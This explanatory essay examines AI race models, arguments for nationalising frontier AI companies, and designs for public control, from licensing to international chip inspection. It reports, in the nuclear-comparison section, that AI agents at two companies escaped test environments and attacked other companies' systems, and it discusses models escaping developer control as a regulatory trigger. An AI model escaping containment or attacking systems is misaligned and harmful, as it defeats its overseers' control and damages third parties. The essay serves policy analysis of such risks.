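When *µ* = 1, the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams affects who wins as much as dropping every precaution does. Two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) then each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five bitter rivals, it is 80 per cent. If enmity falls by half (*e* = 0.5), two teams take full precautions, but five still run a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

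Risk therefore rises with the number of teams and their hostility, and falls when skill matters more than cutting corners. Information about capabilities also tends to raise risk, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When two bitter rivals can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds, because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. In 2013 most developers had little idea how close they were to powerful AI. Companies now publish test scores with every release, which moves them nearer to the riskier case. However, secrecy makes agreements between teams harder to reach.

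Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, having more teams makes the winner more likely to be a strong team that has no need to gamble.

The model assumes that making AI safer always slows development, that there is one race with one winner, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the AI industry, the lead changes hands several times a year, and customers may prefer a safer product. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR CEO Alex Karp Calls For AI Accountability* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". If he is right, competition rewards some kinds of care, but it may not reward care against rare disasters, because customers cannot see that risk when they choose a product.

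The teams in the model cut corners even though each one suffers the disaster in full, with no limited liability to protect it. This is a reason to doubt that developers will be careful just because they and their children would die too. A shared danger gives everyone a reason to slow down together, but it gives each team much less reason to slow down alone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this logic to an extreme. In its model, the players expect to suffer the same catastrophe whoever deploys first, so its size does not affect their choice and they race. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race for ever if the risk is low but stop if it is high. Theory alone therefore does not show that companies would race towards a disaster they thought likely.

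Gan's own model estimates how much of the problem comes from rivalry and how much from the externality. Three companies race from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. They take 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule on how much computing power each may use for research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The desire to beat the others accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference. The rest arises because each company considers only its own share of the danger it creates.

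Gan offers these figures as an illustration, not as estimates. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, rivalry explains 44 per cent of the difference. Slowing down could even increase the danger if most of it came from having a powerful model in use rather than from the jump to the next one, because the world would be exposed for longer.

In Gan's model, when one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety gain. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before. Even Gan's common rule serves only the companies' joint interests, because it leaves out losses to outsiders.

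Evidence from people's behaviour is thinner. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simulated race in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but raised that player's risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

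The experimenters predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Players more often chose the unsafe move after an opponent had done so. They also tended to take more risks when they were behind, though that result was significant in only one of two full analyses. These findings fit the race model, but the experimenters looked for them after their main predictions had failed. A setback affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment tests competitive pressure, not indifference to strangers.

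In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Sanders (2026) note that people who feared unrestrained corporate development of AI founded OpenAI and later Anthropic. They argue that the same market incentives co-opted both companies.

### Governments race too

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include profit, so its teams could be government ministries as well as companies. Hostility may be greater between governments than between companies whose staff move between them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

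Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), which defends private development, argues that an American moratorium would give rival states a dangerous advantage. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, answers that arms-race talk makes any limit on corporate power look unpatriotic, and that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive.

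The economist Jeffrey Sachs, writing in Common Dreams in October 2026, calls the race a standard collective-action problem, the kind people solve with binding agreements and monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. Sachs says Washington has not offered Beijing a verifiable agreement on frontier AI. After meeting President Xi in September, President Trump rejected cooperation, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

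The race model is therefore a stronger argument for a single rule covering all the racers than for public ownership. Private competition adds a second race inside each country, which a government can end by law without any foreign agreement. How far this would set the country back against foreign rivals depends on how large its lead is and on whether competition among its companies keeps it ahead.

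### Decisions that affect everyone

The political argument is that some decisions about frontier AI seriously affect people who never agreed to them and cannot easily escape them. Those who make such decisions should be accountable to the people affected, through some procedure that lets them object and, if need be, reverse the decision. But a company's managers answer to its owners and, less directly, to its customers. The argument does not assume that managers are careless or mainly interested in money.

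The economic argument would not apply to a firm that estimated every risk correctly and paid in full for every harm. But that firm would still decide how much danger to strangers a new medicine justifies, which users get the strongest model, and which questions the model refuses to answer. Reasonable people disagree about these decisions, and skill at building AI does not resolve the disagreement. Someone who would object to a wise and generous landowner running their town without elections could object to the firm for the same reason.

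Private companies make many decisions that affect outsiders, such as closing a shop that a village depends on, and few people would want a public vote on each one. The argument for public control therefore needs a threshold, which its supporters base on how many people a decision affects, how badly, and whether it can be undone. A release that might end many kinds of office work, or help someone start an epidemic, plausibly passes that threshold, but most chatbot updates and DNA orders do not. In biology, the decision that affects everyone is which sequences and customers all suppliers must check.

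Taken literally, "everyone" also counts against control by national governments. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, so an American licensing authority would answer, at best, to American voters about risks that the rest of the world shares. It would still be more accountable than a board of directors, but the principle points to international control.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

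In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, starts from the fact that no private company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon. He cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that the most powerful AI systems may soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft. Anthropic and OpenAI had both just disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Daalder concludes that if AI's builders are right, states should control the technology and perhaps own it.

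Nuclear weapons, though, have one purpose, while AI has many. Citizens lost nothing they wanted to use in daily life when governments monopolised nuclear weapons, but a monopoly on general-purpose AI would affect medicine, schools, journalism and office work. *Reason* compares AI with electricity instead, citing an 1889 cartoon of a lineman's body smouldering in the wires above a horrified crowd. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central political control.

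This objection works against government ownership but not against government control in general. Sachs notes that when Congress opened nuclear power to private industry in 1954, it required companies to have a federal licence. So even within nuclear technology, governments own the weapons and license civilian uses. Daalder himself mentions drug companies, which must run years of trials before selling products that people badly need. Electricity is an awkward example for *Reason*, because American electric utilities still need federal or state approval to issue securities.

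Daalder concedes a second difference. Nuclear weapons need fissile material and large industrial plants, which are hard to get and easy to see, while the barriers to advanced AI are falling every month. A reader who replied to his essay thought this weakened the comparison more than he admitted, because there is no material to guard and copies of AI models are already in circulation. Sachs partly disagrees, since the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories and training a frontier model takes a huge data centre. Inspectors could monitor those sites and check who is training new frontier models, but this would not control model weights already in circulation.

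The nuclear precedent is also less encouraging than Daalder's conclusion suggests. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control, but the plan failed almost at once. Instead, rival states owned the technology and, as Daalder himself says, came close to catastrophe more than once. He proposes that the European Union buy Anthropic, an idea he admits sounds outlandish. This would give the company a more accountable owner but leave its competitors racing. It would also give officials great power, which has been dangerous in the past.

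### Selling shares in a catastrophic risk

Sachs connects the economic and political arguments through company law. He argues that limited liability is a privilege the state grants to investors, justified by the expectation that insurance, regulation or compensation will cover the harm a company does to others. When a chemical plant explodes, for example, victims can claim on insurance and compensation funds. These remedies assume that money can make up for the harm afterwards, which it cannot do for a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity. He concludes that only rules that apply beforehand can work, such as licences, independent tests and a legal power to stop deployment.

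Sachs wrote this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters had seen a draft of the prospectus, which warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sachs observed that such warnings might protect the company from shareholder lawsuits but did nothing for the public, which bears the risk "without ever having been asked". He wanted Congress to require a federal licence for any such offering, and suggested that executives who override safety findings should be personally liable, without insurance to cover them. Personal liability would bypass the protection that limited liability gives owners, though no executive could pay for a disaster on the scale he had in mind either.

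His most practical worry was that a stock offering makes it harder to stop later. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years and could not cancel about 80 per cent of it, so it would have to pay over $400 billion even if it paused development. Once pension and index funds held the shares, millions of households would also have a reason to oppose a slowdown.

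Anthropic still went public on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering ever. Investors, who can lose only what they put in, were willing to buy, as Sachs's account would predict. But he overstated his case in saying that no American authority could halt a deployment. The Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 in June had shown that one could, although it used a private letter, not the public procedure he wanted.

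### Two calls for nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) takes the political argument much further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on the news site Zeteo on 30 October. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. He attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic under which regulators could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. He says Anthropic wants permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms lawful. His stronger objection is that a company was writing the rule on how much danger the public must accept before its government may step in.

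When readers took the column for a bailout plan, Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the matter was "a sovereignty question". A year earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he had argued that if AI is as vital to national security as its owners say when they want public money, it is too important to leave to a few billionaires. He hoped to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national security, though he doubted it could support outright nationalisation.

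Alex Karp, chief executive of the data and defence company Palantir, also raised nationalisation, but from the opposite direction. On 17 September 2026 he told the television channel CNBC that AI companies might have to be nationalised. Several outlets reported this as a demand, but NDTV's fuller account shows that he was mostly describing what he thought the AI companies wanted. He started from the principle that "you're liable for your own actions", with civil and criminal penalties for anyone who builds something capable of destroying a tenth of the world. He said companies facing claims on that scale could escape them only by asking the government to take them over. Asked whether it should, he said he was unsure.

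Ackerman wants to take power away from the owners, while the deal Karp describes would rescue them. The deal would shift the unpaid nine-tenths of the harm from victims to taxpayers, and it would make the harm less likely only if the government also changed how the companies worked. Karp doubted that a company with such liabilities could go public, but Anthropic's offering proved him wrong. He also has a commercial interest, since Palantir promotes open models as a way for businesses to keep control of their data. In the same interview, he accused providers of closed models of taking customers' ideas.

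Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has conceded part of the political argument. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that he said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that this did not seem very likely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

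### Whether the warnings are marketing

Daalder, Sachs and Ackerman all rely on warnings from the people who build AI. Those people may exaggerate, because saying that a product could end the world can make it seem worth buying. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", felt he had to deny that such predictions were a "marketing stunt". Ackerman suspects they may be one, and calls the industry's leaders "con men cosplaying as Oppenheimers".

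This suspicion weakens his column, because if the danger is invented, AI is not a weapon of mass destruction and he needs another reason to seize it. He does give another reason, which is that AI may destroy jobs. He also says that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. This uncertainty supports a public right to inspect them, whichever is true.

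A prospectus is poor evidence of what a company believes, because lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect it from lawsuits. Statements that could cost the company money deserve more weight. Mint's *Palantir's Karp joins Altman, Amodei, Musk in calling for AI guardrails* reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development, and OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Even these statements might serve a leading company that wanted rules its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

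The economic argument requires only that the danger be more than negligible, not that the warnings be accurate. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. If he were exaggerating fifty-fold, the chance would still be 0.5 per cent, the same as in the invented example, though his estimate was for AI as a whole and not a single release. The political argument depends on the warnings even less, since AI would affect nearly everyone's work even if it never caused a catastrophe.

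### A careful company and an elected government

Voters chose a government, and that government has chosen to leave most of these decisions to companies. Trump has called concerns about AI risk a "hoax". A defender of private control can say that the arrangement is therefore democratic, because Congress could change it at any time. This is the hardest objection for the political argument. The argument can still justify requiring that public officials know what the companies are doing and have a lawful power to intervene, and that companies do nothing that would make a later change of policy useless. But it cannot justify requiring officials to be more cautious than companies. If these conditions were met and Congress still decided to leave releases to the companies, much of the complaint would disappear.

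Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons tests how far critics of private control will follow their own principle. Defense Undersecretary Emil Michael objected that the military depended on a single provider that wanted "to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". He was making the political argument on behalf of an elected government, against a company that was trying to prevent harm. Many critics would side with Anthropic here. They can do so consistently by pointing out that an official's demand in a contract dispute is not a law, and that even a majority should respect citizens' rights. But they then have to accept that public control also needs limits, and that in this case a private company insisted on them.

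## What public control would look like

Proposals for public control of frontier AI range from a few weeks of early access for government testers to an international laboratory that would train the models itself. Each would take some decisions away from company managers, but they differ widely in who would control the model, pay the costs and employ the staff.

| Design | Who holds the model | Who decides on release | Who pays | Staff and owners |
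|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for testers | The company | The company | The company, plus a small public testing budget | No change |
| Licensing | The company | The licensing authority | The company, perhaps through fees | Both stay, with less freedom |
| Public-private partnership | The company, under state security rules | Company and state, as the contract provides | Both | Staff may need security clearance; owners keep their shares |
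| Equity stake | The company | The company, unless the state's shares carry a veto | Investors, plus public money or computing power | Owners give up part of the profit |
| National laboratories | The state | Public managers answering to Congress | Taxpayers and users | Staff get civil-service pay; owners lose the company |
| Single government project | The state, at secure sites | The project's leaders or board | Mainly taxpayers | Selected researchers move in; other firms may lose the chips they need |
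| International agency | Companies or states, under inspection | National authorities, whose rules the agency checks | Member states | Little change |
| Shared international laboratory | The member states jointly | A joint governing body | Member states and partner companies | Companies fold their frontier projects into it |

Nearly all of these designs are for AI. In biology the main question is narrower: who must check DNA orders, and how.

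### Early access for government testers

The United States already uses the lightest form of public control, a voluntary testing framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. A developer can release its model whatever the federal testers find. The White House finished the testing rules by August but did not publish them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results or say who took part. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model passed, failed or was never tested.

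The federal testing centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its findings. Its staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics see this as a threat to their independence, while others hope it will bring more money.

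Testers who cannot refuse a release do not control it, but they can give officials time to protect government systems that a new model could attack, and they can tell officials when to use other powers. But those powers may be improvised, as the export controls on Fable 5 were. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, complained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that officials had imposed them "with about 90 minutes' notice". OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A voluntary procedure backed by an unpredictable power is bad for companies, which cannot plan around that power, and for the public, which cannot see how officials use it.

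### Powers to stop a model

The European Union has written such a power into law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by testing a model itself, requiring the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fining the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. It is therefore unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

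The United States has no comparable federal law. In January 2027 Democrats will take control of Congress with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will face a president who prefers corporate "self-policing", and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) finds no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Bills not passed before the new Congress meets will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

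The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its requirements grow with the developer's size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The government could also halt the deployment of a dangerous model (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

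The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements in these areas. In November, Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would also require developers to disclose work in which AI systems help build their successors, and to submit that work to audits.

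Two other House proposals differ widely. The SAFE AI Act, which exists only as an outline, would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a minimum that states could build on. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause all systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is running, and to ban superintelligence permanently. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

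### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Ackerman attacked this bill's threshold for blocking a model (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the other conditions. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours.

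Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would decide whether to block a model "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The bill would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

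Evaluators would certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Only Congress could tighten the rules later, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned only some of the company's ideas into legal language. Zvi reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

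Bullock was less hostile than most critics. In comments quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he gave Anthropic some credit for proposing a "pretty reasonable" bill and praised its rules on auditors' access to information. He also saw a reason to limit the power to shut down models, since a president who disliked a particular company could abuse it. Anthropic had reason to fear this after its dispute with the Pentagon and the June controls.

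This is a good reason to involve a court, but it does not justify the other obstacles in the draft. Congress could, for example, let the department suspend a model immediately, with the order lapsing unless a judge confirmed it within two weeks. That would protect the company from a long arbitrary shutdown without making the public wait for a trial while the danger was imminent.

### A licence to train or release

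A licence requires a company to show that its model is safe enough, whereas a power to stop models requires the government to show that a model is dangerous. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was when Anthropic judged whether Fable 5 could help someone make a biological weapon.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how licensing could grow out of a duty to notify the government about large training runs:

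1. Before training, the developer submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to write one.
2. As the risks rise, the regulator's approval becomes compulsory, as it is for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments.
3. Independent testers examine the finished model. The regulator may approve its release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.
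4. A company that refuses oversight cannot buy enough advanced chips to train another frontier model.

Requiring approval before training would also cover models that companies use only internally. But it would have to rely on predictions, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Belfield therefore uses computing power as a rough guide to danger. This keeps the burden on a few large companies, but algorithms have improved quickly since 2024, so models below any fixed threshold get more capable every year.

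Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed the strictest version, in a framework that is not yet a bill. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and executives would have to certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that boards would also need a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and that no company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. The framework does not define an AI company, so it is unclear which businesses would need a charter.

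In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball opposes any licensing of AI like that for new drugs. He thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency to handle, and that industry and anti-AI groups would both put political pressure on it. He also thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over a technology that affects nearly everything. He prefers transparency rules and private organisations that check companies' safety claims. He wrote this at a think tank and has since joined OpenAI, where Furman University's *AI in America* lists him as Head of Strategic Futures.

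He also worries about delay. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that companies recover much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before rivals catch up. Every week spent waiting for approval uses up some of that time.

A narrow licence answers much of the objection about breadth. The authority could ignore bias, copyright and bad medical advice, and check only whether a model gives serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or might escape control. Ball himself names cyberattacks and biological weapons as risks that deserve special transparency. To reduce delay, testers could start during training, and if the rule applied to every developer, each would lose less ground to its rivals.

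His worry about political pressure is harder to answer. An agency that can refuse a release can also refuse it for bad reasons, and Jayapal's plan to have Congress vote on each large company's charter would make this worse. Fixed deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal would help, but only if the courts enforced them.

### Soft nationalisation and equity stakes

A government can also gain influence without passing a licensing law. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually starts with public money, government contracts, allocation of computing power, export controls and security vetoes rather than a seizure. By this definition, he writes, nationalisation is already under way. The US government has bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its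 shares. In India, the government may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam, which has used publicly funded computing power.

At the end of the Fable 5 affair, the government gained such influence over Anthropic's future releases, on terms that Congress never voted on. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models", and to report malicious activity.

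Equity stakes have a different weakness, because a state that owns part of an AI company profits when regulators treat the company leniently. Kalash would therefore put the shares in a separate public fund, limit or suspend their voting rights, and rule out special treatment under competition, liability and safety law. The state would not automatically rescue the company if it failed.

With those safeguards, a stake would give the public a share of the profits but almost no control. In the previous section's invented example, a 5 per cent stake would bring the public $1 billion of the firm's earnings, compared with $50 billion of expected harm. If the shares came with a veto, the public would get some control, but the conflict of interest would return. A licence would be a better option for anyone who mainly wants safer decisions.

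### Turning the companies into national laboratories

In August 2026, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed public ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if investors lost faith in the companies. They would split each failed company in two. Its researchers would join a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and its data centres would become something like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated charges.

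The laboratories would publish how their models work, carry no advertising and train new models only when the public benefit justified the cost. Researchers would move to civil-service pay, and neither executives nor investors would get a large exit payout. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, though none trains models near the frontier.

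Investors have not lost confidence so far, as Anthropic's stock market debut in November showed. Taking over a healthy company would be far more expensive than taking over a failing one, because the US Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. For Anthropic alone, the price could exceed $1 trillion. Ackerman, who wants the owners to get nothing, would have to get around that rule.

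Running the laboratories would also cost a lot. Ball doubts that taxpayers who already dislike private data centres would spend hundreds of billions of dollars, or even trillions, on public ones. Anthropic's reported computing commitments alone come to about $52 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the $200 billion federal research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders cite. They would reply that users pay for a utility, so taxpayers would cover only the costs that user fees did not. This works if public models sell as well as private ones, but the proposal applies only when the companies have failed to make enough money.

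Ball's other objection is that a secret government project might not be able to employ foreign nationals, who by his estimate make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies. The June controls gave a hint of this problem, because their ban on foreign nationals applied to Anthropic's own employees, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

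The history of the atomic bomb is somewhat more encouraging about hiring foreign researchers. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in 1942. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A government could hire foreign researchers if it accepted some risk of espionage, as private companies already do. Many researchers might still refuse to work for civil-service pay when a foreign or private laboratory offered them far more.

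### A single government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than a literal seizure, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He thought no start-up could protect AGI from foreign spies or manage it under a proper chain of command. The government had not announced a merger of this kind by December 2026.

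The concern about theft is reasonable. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had the security needed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, which is the third of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is desirable. She suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to direct computing power to the project, though lawyers dispute this. Companies would stay privately owned but could no longer train frontier models.

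Her most important safeguard is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of each new model. At set checkpoints, work would stop unless the team could make a case for continuing. Either staff or leaders could call an emergency pause, and a dissenting researcher could remain anonymous while a representative argued their case. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks.

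The usual argument for a single project is that it would end the race between companies. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a project with no rivals takes full precautions. But an American merger would not remove the Chinese companies. In the model, merging four American companies that face one Chinese company would leave two rivals. If enmity stayed at half its maximum, the chance of disaster would fall from 60 per cent to zero. If the merger turned the race into a contest between two governments with maximum enmity, the chance would be 50 per cent. A merger could therefore lose most of its benefit if it made the other side more afraid and so more hostile.

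Merging the companies would also remove the check they provide on each other and on the government. Researchers at Amazon found the flaw in Fable 5's filters, and Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's demands partly because it was a separate company. With a single project, no rival would test the model, hire unhappy staff or offer customers an alternative. Officials could also turn the most powerful AI in the country against their opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse includes a power grab from within the project in her list of crises to plan for, but her board would help only if the president obeyed it, and secrecy might stop the public from finding out if he did not.

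Congress could end the domestic race without merging the companies by setting a common limit on speed, like the one in Gan's model. Supporters of a merger therefore need another reason for it, and the best is protection against foreign spies. Strict security rules for private companies might provide much of that protection too.

### An international agency and control of chips

These national designs all leave most of the world without a say. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would help member states share the benefits of AI and would check whether they enforced common safety rules. Companies would keep their models, and national regulators would decide whether to allow their release. The United States and its allies could also pool their frontier training at a few secure sites, in partnership with companies. Belfield thinks this joint project would be more legitimate and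 less open to misuse than one run by a single company or country.

Inspectors cannot look at a computer file and know whether someone has copied it, but they can count chips. Belfield's proposals would work roughly like this:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records who owns it.
2. Owners report every transfer. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that they are where the registry says.
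3. Large data centres send auditors anonymised reports of how much they use their chips.
4. Auditors send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with an undeclared training run cannot answer in time. The auditor learns that the chip is busy but not what it is computing.
5. Inspectors visit the data centres to look for tampering and compare what they find with the reports.
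6. A country that breaks the rules cannot import more advanced chips.

The chip supply chain makes this more practical than it may sound, because many of its steps depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each sensitive item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But Belfield admits that his designs would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, removed the need for huge data centres.

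Recent export controls show that the last step is hard to enforce, and that a threat to cut off chips depends on the credibility of the government making it. American law restricts sales of the best chips to China, but in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments. Until a new rule in November, Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Congress is now considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

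Allies may not cooperate either. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's testing institute until American officials had finished reviewing them. Anthropic appears to have complied, which helps explain why the institute could not test Mythos 5.1 in advance.

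### What the nuclear agreements show

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. Under the plan, which was never adopted, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards, licensed other uses and inspected everywhere. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs, but only once these controls were working.

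Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons, then discuss inspection, and keep their vetoes. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The two sides disagreed largely about who should give something up first. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States kept its weapons. Washington saw Gromyko's plan as a demand to disarm on trust. An AI treaty would raise the same difficulty, because the United States would be asking China to accept inspections while American companies kept their lead. Belfield's plan starts with allies and leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage. This makes it easier to begin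 but postpones the hardest negotiation.

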